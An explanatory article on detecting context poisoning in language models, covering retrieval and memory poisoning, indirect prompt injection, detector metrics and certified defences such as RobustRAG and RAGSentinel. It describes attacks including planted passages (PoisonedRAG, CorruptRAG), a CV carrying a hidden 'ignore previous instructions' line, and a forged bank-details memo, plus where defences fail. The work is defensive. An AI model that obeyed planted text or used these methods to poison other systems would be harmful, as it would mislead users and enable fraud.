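# Detecting Poisoned Context in Language Models: Checking Answers, Monitoring Behaviour and Auditing Sources

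## What context poisoning is and what a detector can see

Context poisoning occurs when false or hostile material in the text a language model reads during use changes its answers or actions. A model's output depends on its parameters, which are fixed by training, and on its context, which is everything it has been given when it starts to answer. In a simple chatbot, the context is the user's question and the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt). Workplace systems add company documents, web pages, emails, database results and notes from earlier sessions, and anyone who can write to one of those sources can add text to the model's context. Defenders can look for poisoning by comparing the output with a source the poisoner could not have changed, watching the model for anomalies, or auditing where the context came from.

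### How text reaches the model

Researchers have studied retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) most closely. In a RAG system, software fetches documents for each question and gives them to the model as evidence. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. An organisation gathers its documents into a corpus D. An encoder turns each document, and later each user's question q, into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. The retriever compares the question's embedding with the stored ones and returns the k most similar documents, D_q. The system joins these to the question to make an augmented query, q′ = (q, D_q), and the model answers from that. The similarity score does not depend on whether a document is true, so a false passage on the right topic can score as well as an accurate one.

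Agents (models that carry out tasks in several steps by calling software tools) also read back what they have stored. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) identify four ways text enters an agent's long-term memory. A message may tell the agent to remember something. The system prompt may contain a standing policy, often as vague as "save relevant information", and the model judges what qualifies. When the context window fills or a session ends, the agent may save a summary of the history. Some agents also turn a completed task into a procedure that they follow in later tasks. In all but the first case, the model decides what to store while web pages, tool outputs and the user's messages are mixed together in its context window.

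Tool results reach the model more directly, because an agent that searches a mailbox or shared drive puts what it finds straight into its context. An attacker can leave a document where such a tool will pick it up. MITRE, an American non-profit, covers this attack in the *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* entry of ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

A model follows such text partly because of how it processes input. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a database engine handles commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token (word fragment) from a run of tokens. A label such as "the following is a document" is more tokens, so it can shift the prediction but cannot enforce a separation between commands and data. Dash and colleagues add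 that when several sources share a context window, the model cannot reliably tell which source each piece of text came from.

Models also rely on supplied documents by design. Developers provide these documents for questions that the model's training doesn't cover or on which it is out of date, so a model that discounted them would be hard to poison but of little use. *TRIS* (Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG systems as trusting every retrieved passage by default, and notes that planted passages can override a correct answer the model learned in training.

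Training-data poisoning is a separate problem, in which an attacker corrupts the examples a model or retriever learns from and thereby changes its parameters. Context poisoning does not change the parameters, so removing the false document before the next question ends its influence, unless the system has copied it into memory. Memory makes the two problems more similar. Sotiropoulos (2026) observes in *Agentic Security* that developers increasingly adapt agents through memory instead of retraining them, which moves risks from controlled training pipelines into running systems.

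### Distinctions that matter for detection

Poisoned text may carry a hidden instruction or a false fact. In David C's example of indirect prompt injection, a job applicant's CV contains a concealed line telling the screening model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A detector can look for such lines because an order addressed to a machine is out of place in a CV, although David C warns that attackers can rephrase these orders in endless ways to get past a list of forbidden phrases. A false fact, such as a claim that a company faces bankruptcy, is written in the same register as the true sentences around it. Dash and colleagues call payloads with recognisable wording "strong-signal". They call an invented company policy "weak-signal" because its wording is no different from that of a real one. In their experiments, defences built against prompt injection only partly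 covered memory poisoning.

An attacker may add a document or edit an existing one. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) lists several possible routes, including Wikipedia pages, fake news and malicious websites that a system collects from the internet, and insiders with access to a company's files. It cites a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. An added document has no track record, and the true document remains in the corpus to contradict it. An edited page keeps its age and reputation, and the edit may delete the only correct statement. The paper's formal model covers only added documents and leaves every clean text in place, so its results are weaker evidence about edits.

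Poisoned context also varies in how long it lasts. In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia says that the effect of a prompt injection typically disappears when the conversation ends, while a planted memory may resurface weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. MITRE's *Thread* describes an intermediate case, in which instructions last for the rest of a chat thread, which may span several sessions. One successful write is enough to poison long-term memory. In Dash and colleagues' tests on two agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, attacks succeeded 50.46% of the time on average. *Hidden in Memory*, an ICML 2026 paper, examines fabricated memories about the user that lie dormant and re-emerge across later conversations. Microsoft has found companies trying to plant memories that favour them through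 "Summarize with AI" buttons.

Cisco researchers demonstrated how far the effects of such a write can spread in the coding agent Claude Code. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes how the attack began when a developer cloned a repository, let the agent help, and approved the installation of a dependency. The payload then reached the agent's persistent memory and global configuration, and affected other projects even after a reboot. Anthropic closed this particular route by removing user memories from the system prompt. Such attacks are hard to detect with a monitor that examines one session at a time, because the write and the harm happen in different sessions.

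False information can also enter the context without an attacker. The technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing the video game Pokémon Blue as an agent, with a summary and a list of goals in its context. False statements about the state of the game sometimes got into both, and they often took a very long time to undo. The agent then fixated on impossible goals. For example, it proposed walking in and out of a house to get a guard blocking the way to move. At other times it let its whole team faint to be teleported out of a place it could have left on foot.

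A related error came from Gemini's training. The model spent many hours looking for an item that exists only in later remakes of the game. For a second run, the developers told it to disregard information about the game from its training, which seems to have prevented several such errors. The researchers describe what they saw in these runs but don't count how often the notes went wrong. The case still matters for detection because an audit that looks for an untrusted author would find only that the agent wrote the notes.

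### The 2024 result and the current definitions

PoisonedRAG showed that an attack on retrieval needs little planted text. Zou and colleagues chose target questions, picked a wrong answer for each, and added five passages per question to a corpus of millions of texts. Their attacker could neither read the corpus nor query the model. Each passage had to rank among the top k results for its question and then lead the model to the chosen answer. About 90% of the attacks succeeded. On Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset with 2,681,468 clean texts, 97% succeeded even without access to the retriever.

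Those experiments used models such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, so the exact rates may not apply to 2026 models. The rates also vary with the set-up. Bin Munir and colleagues repeated the attack on GPT-3.5-turbo with 100 questions from each of three datasets, retrieving fifty passages per question, and measured success rates of 64% to 87% without a defence. In another test, on Natural Questions, the rate rose from 0% to 66% as they increased the number of planted passages from one to five. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) presents CorruptRAG, a different attack that plants only one passage per question and outperformed the earlier attacks in the paper's tests. A detector that searches for clusters of near-identical claims would miss this attack, because a single planted passage doesn't form a cluster.

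Security organisations have since given the threat formal names. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, calls it "Memory & Context Poisoning" (entry ASI06) in the list introduced by *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025). Sotiropoulos defines it broadly, as adversaries poisoning RAG stores, memory or context windows to plant false knowledge, bias an agent's reasoning or trigger hidden behaviour across sessions or agents.

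MITRE uses narrower categories. Its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* defines technique AML.T0080, which covers lasting changes to an agent's behaviour made through its memory or a chat thread. Planted documents in a retrieval index come under a separate technique, RAG Poisoning. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* explains that this is one of several techniques ATLAS adopted from the security firm's catalogue. A forged memo in a company's files therefore belongs under ASI06 but not under AML.T0080. Both definitions assume an adversary, so they exclude Gemini's false notes.

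### One false account number, four places to look

Suppose an employee asks a company's AI assistant for a supplier's bank account number to pay an invoice. The retriever returns five passages from the company's files. A contract and two old invoices give the correct number, and an email is only about deliveries. The fifth passage is a short memo, written in ordinary business prose, that says the supplier has changed banks and gives a fraudster's account number. The memo contains no instruction to the model. The assistant reports the new number and cites the memo.

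Zenity Labs describes a very similar attack, now an ATLAS case study. When a user asked Microsoft 365 Copilot for a vendor's bank details, the attacker made it give the attacker's own details instead, alongside references to legitimate-looking files. That attack manipulated the assistant's prompt, so a detector had more to find than it does in the plain memo.

Detection can start in the corpus, before anyone has asked a question. A detector there has plenty of time and can use the memo's provenance (who wrote it, when, and how it got into the files) and every other document that mentions the supplier. But the question is still unknown, so the detector has to treat every claim in every document as a possible target, and the poisoned sentence may be one among millions.

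A detector that sees the retrieved set has only five passages to check, and it can use the question to identify which claim matters. Bin Munir and colleagues' filter works at this point, between the retriever and the model. The detector can see that the memo conflicts with the contract and the invoices. But suppliers do change banks, and then the newest document is the right one to follow. The conflict could mean either an honest update or a fraud, and majority voting among the passages would give the wrong answer for an honest update. If the fraudster had also edited the older files, there would be no conflict to detect.

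While the model generates its answer, a defender with access to its internals can measure how strongly the output depends on each passage, or compare the model's internal activity with its activity on clean material. Without that access, the defender can run the question again with the memo removed, or ask for a closed-book answer, which the model gives from training alone. A closed-book answer is a useful comparison for a question about a country's capital, but a private supplier's account number is unlikely to have been in the training data, so there may be no closed-book answer worth comparing. The model should also copy the number when the memo is genuine, so dependence on the memo is not by itself evidence of poisoning.

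The last thing a detector can check is the answer, or the action that follows from it. A groundedness check tests whether the retrieved documents support the answer, so the false number passes because the memo supports it. Checking the number against a trusted reference, such as a supplier register that only the finance department can change, would expose the mismatch. If an agent makes the payment itself, its trace (the recorded sequence of tool calls with their arguments and results) will show a transfer to an account the company has never paid before. A human check at this stage can also fail. Sotiropoulos outlines a case in which a poisoned memory leads an assistant to report that a supplier payment meets policy, and the finance operator relies on that report to approve the fraudulent payment.

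### How researchers score a detector

Recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of poisoned cases that a detector flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, its recall is 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean cases that it flags. The person who handles the alerts will also want to know the precision, which is the share of alerts that are real. Precision depends on the base rate (the share of all cases that are poisoned) as well as on the detector. Precision measured on a test set in which half the cases are poisoned will therefore be much higher than a company with a mostly clean corpus should expect.

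Many detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more poisoned cases but also flags more clean ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance without requiring a chosen threshold. It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned case above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because AUROC covers all thresholds, including ones nobody would use, two detectors with the same AUROC can differ a good deal in recall at a false-positive rate of 1%.

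Rates also depend on whether a "case" is a document, a question, an answer or a whole session. Flagging the memo among five retrieved passages is much easier than flagging it in the full corpus, so the two rates are not comparable. Studies of RAG defences often report an attack success rate instead, which is the share of targeted questions that receive the attacker's answer. An assistant that refused every question would score zero, the best possible result, so studies should also report the share of correct answers.

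These measurements hold only for the attacks tested. An adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the detector, can reduce recall without changing the false-positive rate, because the clean cases stay the same. Bin Munir and colleagues distinguish four levels of such knowledge, from an attacker unaware of the defence to one who knows its models and thresholds. They tested their filter against the lower two.

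## What follows from arithmetic and proof

Some limits on detection follow from counting alone, so they apply to any model, corpus or attack. They concern how many alerts are real when attacks are rare, how much we can learn from a sample of test questions, and how many poisoned documents it takes to change the result of a vote.

### Rare attacks

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 questions and 1% of them have poisoned context. Its recall is 90% and its false-positive rate is 5%. It flags 90 of the 100 poisoned cases, but it also flags 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Whoever handles the alerts receives 585 of them, and only 90, about 15%, are real. The general formula is:

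precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

The table changes one quantity at a time.

| Change from the example | Alerts per 10,000 | Real alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 585 | 90 | 15% |
| Recall rises to 100% | 595 | 100 | 17% |
| False-positive rate falls to 1% | 189 | 90 | 48% |
| False-positive rate falls to 0.1% | 100 | 90 | 90% |
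| Base rate falls to 0.1% | 509 | 9 | 2% |
| Base rate rises to 10% | 1,350 | 900 | 67% |
| Base rate rises to 50% | 4,750 | 4,500 | 95% |

Perfect recall would barely help, because the 495 false alarms would remain. Reducing the false-positive rate helps far more. For half the alerts to be real, that rate has to be about as low as the base rate of attacks. It would have to fall to about 0.9% in the example, and to about 0.09% at a base rate of one in a thousand.

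Test sets usually hide this problem. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. Abbasi et al. used the same formula to calculate that one detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would have a precision of only 7.6% if 2% of sessions were attacks. The calculation assumes that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same as attacks become rarer, but they may change if a company's ordinary documents are harder to judge than the clean cases in the test.

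False alarms on single passages also add up. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of clean passages and a system retrieves ten passages per question, about 40% of clean questions will set off at least one alarm, assuming the errors are independent. Requiring two detectors to agree reduces false alarms. Two independent detectors like the one in the example would together have a recall of 81% and a false-positive rate of 0.25%, which raises precision from 15% to 77%. But real detectors often make the same mistakes, and if both flag unusual wording in clean passages, adding the second prevents few false alarms.

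The precision a defender needs depends on what happens after an alert. A false alert does little harm if it only removes one of ten passages that largely repeat each other, but much more if it stops a payment and someone has to investigate. People who find that most alerts are false may also stop reading them carefully.

### Sampled test questions

A defender can also look for poisoning by asking the system questions whose correct answers are known. Suppose the corpus covers 10,000 question topics, an attacker has poisoned ten of them, and the defender tests 200 topics at random. The sample has a 98% chance of missing any given poisoned topic. Its chance of missing all ten is about 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, so its chance of including at least one is about 18%. To raise that to 95%, the defender would have to test about 2,600 topics, more than a quarter of the total.

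Even these figures assume that every test of a poisoned topic exposes the poison. The planted passage may not come up if the tester words the question differently from the attacker's target question. If a test exposes the poison 90% of the time, the chance of finding any poison falls from 18% to 17%.

A clean result from 200 tests is therefore weak evidence that the corpus is clean. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard rule of thumb that if n trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about 3/n. With 200 random tests the bound is 1.5%, which would allow for 150 poisoned topics out of 10,000, while the example has only ten.

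Defenders can improve their chances by testing questions that an attacker would want to target. *Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) assumes that the attacker first selects the target questions and then picks a false answer for each. Suppose the defender lists 500 topics on which a false answer would be profitable, such as bank details and login instructions, and eight of the ten poisoned topics are on the list. If the defender tests 200 topics from the list at random, each of the eight has a 60% chance of being missed. The chance of missing all eight is only 1.7%, so the same number of tests now gives the defender a 98% chance of finding at least one.

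That gain depends on guessing the attacker's aims correctly. If the list has no relation to what the attacker chose, the chance of success returns to 18%, and if the attacker anticipates the list and avoids it entirely, the chance is zero. The defender could guard against this by running 150 tests on the list and 50 on the other 9,500 topics. This lowers the chance of success to 94% when the list is good, and raises it from zero to about 5% when the attacker has avoided the list.

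Each test also needs a trusted answer, and no reference can supply one for every question that retrieval is meant to answer. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) assume that the model's own knowledge is unavailable or unreliable, since otherwise retrieval would be unnecessary. In their tests, Llama-2-7B correctly answered 2% of short-answer questions from RealtimeQA, a dataset about current news, without retrieval and 61% with it. On Natural Questions, the figures were 10% and 57%. Newer models know more, but they cannot learn this morning's news or a company's private files from training.

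If a trusted reference covered every question, the model could use it instead of the corpus. Answer checks are therefore most useful for a limited set of facts that someone can maintain separately, such as suppliers' account numbers.

### Voting among documents

When no reference exists, a defender can compare the retrieved documents with each other. RobustRAG, by Xiang and colleagues, was the first defence with a proven guarantee against corrupted retrieval. It prompts the model with each passage separately, rather than with all of them at once, and then combines the answers, so a poisoned passage can corrupt only the answer generated from it.

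For multiple-choice questions, the system takes a majority vote. Suppose the clean documents give the leading answer *a* votes and the runner-up *b* votes, and an attacker replaces *k* of those documents. In the worst case, all *k* had supported the leader and their replacements all support the runner-up. The leader then has *a − k* votes and the runner-up has *b + k*. The leader still wins if *a − k > b + k*, that is, if its original margin, *a − b*, is greater than *2k*.

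With nine documents split 7 to 2, the margin is five. Two poisoned documents change the vote to 5–4, so the attack fails, but a third changes it to 4–5 and the attack succeeds. Promoting an answer that had no votes would be harder, because it would start from zero instead of two. Xiang and colleagues instead count only the clean passages that remain after the replacement, and require a margin greater than *k* among those. In the worst case the two rules are the same, because the replacement has already removed *k* of the leader's votes.

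Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" should count as the same vote. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards keywords with low counts. The model writes the final answer from the remaining keywords without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the model's next-token probabilities across the passages. No probability can exceed one, so each poisoned passage has limited influence.

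Xiang and colleagues tested the system with ten passages per question, one of them poisoned. With the keyword method and the model Mistral-7B, it answered 71% of the RealtimeQA short-answer questions correctly when nothing was poisoned. For 38% of the questions, they could certify that the answer would be correct whatever the poisoned passage contained, even if the attacker knew exactly how the defence worked. Under two actual attacks the system still answered 72% correctly, so those attacks did far less damage than the proof allows for. Each dataset supplied only 100 questions, so the margin of error is about ten percentage points. Certified accuracy fell to zero when five of the ten passages were poisoned.

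These certificates describe performance on a benchmark, because computing them requires the clean passages and the correct answer. An operator handling a live question has neither. With a simple vote, however, the operator can work backwards from the observed margin. Restoring *k* replaced documents can change the margin by at most *2k*, so if the observed margin is greater than *2k*, the clean documents would have produced the same winner.

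The clean documents need a larger lead before an attack to keep such a margin after it. Pandey and colleagues show that a vote among *N* sources that initially agree on the right answer still gives that answer when up to *(N − 1)/2* of them are corrupted, but the operator can prove it afterwards only when up to *(N − 1)/4* are, with both limits rounded down. If two of nine unanimous documents were replaced, the vote would be 7 to 2. The margin of five is greater than four, so the operator could still certify the answer. But the operator cannot tell from the votes how many documents are poisoned, and so has to assume a value for *k*.

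Later systems tried to keep more of the documents' content. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) argue in *ReliabilityRAG* that reducing answers to keywords or token probabilities loses too much information. Their system also answers from each document separately, but then uses another model to find which answers contradict each other. It keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't conflict, breaking ties in favour of higher-ranked documents, and the language model reads that set together. If the contradiction test never makes a mistake, the system keeps exactly the clean documents whenever they are the majority. If the test can make mistakes, the proof requires that at most a fifth of the documents are poisoned and that the error rates stay below certain limits. Even then, the proof shows only that success is highly probable when there are many documents.

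Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *PRA-RAG*, compare groups of documents instead, and their proof requires most of the possible groups to be entirely clean. Ten documents can form 120 groups of three. One poisoned document leaves 84 clean groups, but two leave only 56, which is less than half. The guarantee can therefore fail even when eight of the ten documents are clean. It also limits only how far poisoning can shift the meaning of the selected text, as measured by its embedding, and changing a digit in an account number could shift that embedding only slightly.

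### What RAGSentinel certifies

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for a majority in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. A separate encoder encodes the question alone and then with each document in turn. The difference between the two encodings represents what that document adds. The system subtracts the average difference, which mostly reflects the shared topic, and finds the geometric median of what remains, the point with the smallest total distance to all the documents. A minority of outliers can move this point only a limited distance. RAGSentinel scores each document by its distance from the median and from its nearest neighbours, removes the outliers, and gives the language model the half of the documents closest to the consensus.

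The theorem assumes that fewer than half of the retrieved documents are poisoned, that the clean documents lie close together, and that every poisoned document lies at least a minimum distance from every clean one. If the gap between the groups is also wide enough, the selected context contains no poisoned documents. With ten retrieved documents, the model would receive five clean ones.

That guarantee covers the context but does not ensure a correct answer. Clean documents can be irrelevant or out of date, and the filter may discard the only useful one. In one of the paper's examples, the model had to say which network had broadcast an episode of a television series. The document closest to the consensus was about an educational video on teenage love, but the model still answered correctly because other selected documents named the network.

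The theorem's conditions are also demanding. When one document in ten is poisoned, subtracting the average puts the centre of the clean documents only a tenth as far from the origin as it is from the poisoned document. The theorem requires this distance from the origin to be more than 1.25 times the largest distance between any two clean documents. The distance from the clean centre to the poisoned document must therefore be more than 12.5 times that largest distance.

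Real documents may not be so well separated. In another of the paper's examples, about withdrawals from a retirement account, a clean document had a higher outlier score (1.95) than one of the two poisoned documents (1.84). The theorem's conditions cannot have held there, because they would place every poisoned document further out than every clean one. The filter still removed both poisoned documents, along with two clean ones. So RAGSentinel's low attack success rates are mainly an experimental finding, and the theorem covers only some of the cases in which the filter works.

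Those rates rise well before the poisoned documents become a majority. When ten documents were retrieved, the attack's average success rate across three datasets was 6% with one poisoned document, 12% with two, 22% with three and 36% with four. Quan and colleagues also tested adaptive attacks, whose designers knew the filter's steps but could not access its encoder. With one poisoned document, these succeeded at most 11% of the time.

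The precision formula applies to this filter too. On Natural Questions, it flagged 6% of clean documents and missed 5% of poisoned ones. One document in ten was poisoned in that test, so about 64% of the flagged documents were poisoned. If only one in a thousand were poisoned, that figure would be below 2%. Removing clean documents does little harm when other documents contain the same information.

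### Where the guarantees stop

All these guarantees fail when most of the relevant documents are poisoned. The attack by Zou and colleagues planted five passages per question, which could fill half of a ten-passage context. Kim and colleagues tested four false passages for every clean one on Natural Questions. Attacks on Google's Gemini succeeded 89% of the time without a defence, 69% with RobustRAG and 2% with Kim and colleagues' own filter, RAGDefender. This filter treats unusually similar passages as suspicious, whereas a voting system treats agreement as a sign of truth.

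Counting documents can also overstate the clean majority if they share a source. Three news articles copied from one press release give three votes, but an attacker who corrupts the press release controls them all. Pandey and colleagues count the smallest number of independent parties that an attacker would have to corrupt to remove all the evidence for a fact. They applied an approximate version of this count to 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists. A vote needs at least three sources to withstand one corrupted source, but only about 15% of those listed had support from three or more issuing authorities, and about three-quarters had just one. These counts may overstate independent support, because authorities that look separate may rely on the same data.

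Voting cannot help when only one document contains the answer. Suppose the supplier's memo were the only file that gave an account number. A genuine memo and a forged one could contain the same text, so any rule that accepted the first would also accept the second. Pandey and colleagues prove more generally that no system can safely act on a fact from a single source that might be corrupt, unless the system has a trusted anchor, such as a bank's own record of who holds the account.

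Questions that require several documents are a different problem. To find out where a film's director was born, a system may need one page that names the director and another that gives the birthplace. Neither page answers the question alone, so a model asked about each page separately replies "I don't know" both times. Xiang and colleagues restricted their study to questions that a single passage can answer. When Quan and colleagues ran RobustRAG on HotpotQA, a dataset of multi-document questions, its accuracy without any attack was 55% to 57%, compared with 71% to 76% for undefended systems.

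RobustRAG can put several passages in each group so that the model reads them together, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten passages in groups of up to three make four groups. Even if all four agree, the vote can withstand only one corrupted group, since two would produce a tie. The two pages needed to answer the question may also end up in different groups.

*Minimum-Cost Robust Evidence Certificates for Horn Reasoning under Correlated Source Failures* (2026) addresses conclusions that follow from several facts joined by explicit rules. Its method searches for a set of evidence from which the conclusion would still follow after any *k* sources were withdrawn, and treats records that depend on the same source as failing together. For the film question, this means having backup evidence for both the director's name and the birthplace, because the answer depends on both. The method needs facts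 and rules in formal notation, so someone must first translate the documents correctly. Its guarantee is also "relative to a trust boundary, not objective truth", which means that the conclusion follows from the accepted records, but those records may be false.

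## Experiments that check answers against a reference

An answer can follow correctly from a system's documents and still be false, because the documents may be false. To catch this, a defender has to compare the answer with a reference. Researchers have used the retrieved documents, the model's closed-book answer, the results of a second search, and outside databases of verified facts. These references differ mainly in how easily a poisoner could have changed them.

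### The retrieved documents

Groundedness checks work well against hallucinations, the false statements that a model makes up. If a report gives a company's revenue as $4 million and the answer says $6 million, the check gives the answer a low score because the report doesn't support it. Many of these checks use natural language inference (NLI), in which a classifier reads a document and the answer and estimates the probability that the document entails the answer, contradicts it or does neither.

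In the supplier example, the fraudster's account number gets a high groundedness score because the forged memo entails it. The correct number would also score well, because the contract and the invoices support it, so the score does not distinguish the two answers. If the retriever had returned only the memo, the correct number would score worse than the false one. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the evaluation tools RAGAS and ARES have the same limitation, since they measure faithfulness to the retrieved text and not whether that text is trustworthy.

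Giri and colleagues, who work at Tampere University in Finland, built a detector that combines a groundedness check with other signals. It calculates a Trust Index:

T = 0.40F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how strongly the retrieved documents entail the answer, C measures how well the documents agree with one another, and P estimates the probability of poisoning. To calculate P, the detector looks for phrases typical of injected instructions, odd formatting, contradictions within and between documents, and documents whose embeddings lie far from the rest. All values range from 0 to 1, and the detector flags any case where T is below 0.5.

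F counts support but not contradiction. The NLI classifier gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 to both off-topic documents and real contradictions, so penalising contradiction would have lowered the score of many harmless cases.

The weights also limit the effect of P, which can lower T by at most 0.25. Suppose the model ignores a poisoned passage and answers from the legitimate ones, so that F and C are both 0.75 while P is 0.9. T is then 0.59, and the case passes despite the high value of P. To prevent this, the detector multiplies T by a damping factor whenever P is above 0.70:

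d = 1 − 0.4 × (P − 0.70) / 0.30

At P = 0.9 the factor is 0.733. It reduces T from 0.59 to 0.43, so the detector flags the case.

Giri and colleagues tested the detector with Llama 3.3 70B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. Each run contained 85 clean samples and 15 poisoned ones. Against a mixture of four attacks, the detector flagged six of the 15 poisoned samples and raised no false alarms, which gives a recall of 40% and an accuracy of 91%. That accuracy is only six percentage points above the 85% that a detector would score by never flagging anything.

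They then recalculated the results with parts of the index removed. The entailment score alone caught none of the poisoned samples. The poison signals alone caught eight, with two false alarms. The full index caught two without damping. With damping, it caught six and raised no false alarms, so adding groundedness and consistency to the poison signals removed two false alarms but lost two detections.

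Recall varied widely with the type of attack. The table also includes a second test, in which a coding assistant retrieved from 40 secure-coding rules.

| Attack | Change to the document | Recall on TruthfulQA | Recall on coding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instruction | Adds an order to override other material | 100% | 100% |
| Contradiction | Adds a statement that contradicts the text | 53% | 0% |
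| Subtle edit | Adds false qualifiers or hedges | 20% | 0% |
| Entity swap | Replaces a name or number in place | 0% | 58% |

With so few poisoned samples, the margins of error are wide. The 95% interval for recall on TruthfulQA contradictions runs from 30% to 75%, and true recall on entity swaps could be 20% even though the measured recall was zero. The figures may also be slightly low, because a poisoned document counts as missed even when the retriever never returned it.

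If a fraudster changed the account number in the supplier's contract, that would be an entity swap. Such an edit leaves no unusual wording, and Giri and colleagues conclude that no change to the detector's weights or threshold would reveal it. Swaps were easier to catch among the coding rules, where a changed identifier could conflict with other rules. Even there, the detector raised 17 false alarms while catching seven of 12 swaps.

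The groundedness score also depended on the model's writing style. Qwen 3.5 35B tends to hedge, and an opening such as "Based on the provided context" lowers the entailment score of a correct answer. With that model, the detector wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean samples. Setting a separate threshold for each model reduced the problem. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify, the detector's accuracy was only 73%, well below the accuracy of flagging nothing.

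These tests measured whether the detector flagged the poison, but not whether the poison changed the model's answers. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026), a study from the University of Milan, measured that effect. Its system retrieved three passages per question for a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that runs on an ordinary laptop. After retrieval, the experiment's software edited up to three of those passages by swapping a name, changing a number or inserting a negation. The study covers 1,911 generated answers to 37 questions. It replaces an earlier version in which the baseline, meant to be clean, contained one corrupted passage.

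Fasolino calls the model "fooled" when it answers correctly from clean passages but not from the edited ones. The fooled rate rose from 0.4% with no passages changed to 35.7% with one, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three. Because there were only 37 questions, the true rate for three passages could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 92%. These counts include only passages the software actually changed, which were often fewer than it attempted. When it tried to change a number in all three passages, it succeeded only 6% of the time, because most passages contained no suitable number.

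When passages were corrupted, the model did not always repeat the falsehood and often declined to answer instead. Across all runs, 11% of answers contained a planted value when one passage was corrupted, 24% when two were and 15% when all three were. Abstentions rose from 31% of answers with no corruption to 63% with three corrupted passages.

The earlier version of the study also measured support, counting an answer as unsupported if fewer than 30% of its words appeared in the passages the model had received. Because those passages included the corrupted ones, an answer that copied the poison scored as well supported. The measure also counted every abstention as supported. As corruption increased, the share of unsupported answers fell from 28.9% to 12.2%, so the system appeared to become better grounded.

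Comparing the answers with the original passages would not have solved the problem, because the phrase "located in Madrid, Spain, not France" shares 67% of its words with the true text about the Eiffel Tower, well above the threshold. The new version of the study records every edit and searches the answer for the planted value. That works in an experiment, but a defender doesn't know which value to search for.

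Abstentions became more common as corruption increased, but they are an unreliable sign of poisoning. The model also abstained in 31% of the cases where the software had found nothing to edit, and in all 147 runs where it received three true but irrelevant passages, so frequent abstentions may only mean that retrieval is working badly. Abstaining also does not show that the model has rejected the poison. Of the answers that repeated a planted value, 58% also declined to commit, typically by quoting the false value and then saying that the context was insufficient.

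### The model's closed-book answer

Fasolino also asked the model the same questions without any documents. It answered 83.7% correctly, compared with 77.6% when it had clean passages. The comparison isn't exact because the instructions had to differ, but on these questions about well-known subjects, the model's memory was at least as accurate as retrieval. When told to answer only from the context, however, the model never used its memory, even if the passages were useless, so a defender who wants a closed-book answer has to ask for it separately.

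In *Astute RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024), the model first writes a passage from its own knowledge, or nothing if it has nothing reliable to offer. The software adds this passage to the retrieved ones and labels each with its source. The model then groups the passages that agree, notes where the groups conflict and discards irrelevant material. Finally, it proposes an answer for each group and chooses the one it judges most reliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the criteria for that choice, which include how often a claim appears and whether several sources confirm it. An attacker can meet both of these criteria by planting several matching passages.

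Wang and colleagues also measured how often a model and its documents disagree under ordinary conditions. They asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. The model's own knowledge conflicted with the search results on 19.2% of the questions. In those conflicts, the model was right 47.4% of the time and the documents were right 52.6%, so the disagreement alone was almost no help in deciding which to believe.

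The researchers had planted nothing in these search results, so a detector that flagged every disagreement between the model and the results would have a false-positive rate of roughly 19%. If 1% of questions had poisoned context, only about 5% of its alerts would be correct, even if it caught every poisoned case. Newer models may disagree with search results less often, but the false-positive rate would have to be much lower for most alerts to be correct.

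A system can use the closed-book answer to decide which documents to trust, rather than to raise an alarm. *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) first divides the retrieved documents into two groups by their embeddings and removes a group whose members are suspiciously alike. The model then writes up to 50 words about the question from memory, or writes that it doesn't know. It compares this text with the remaining documents, drops material that conflicts or seems manipulative, and decides whether to base its final answer on the documents or on its own knowledge.

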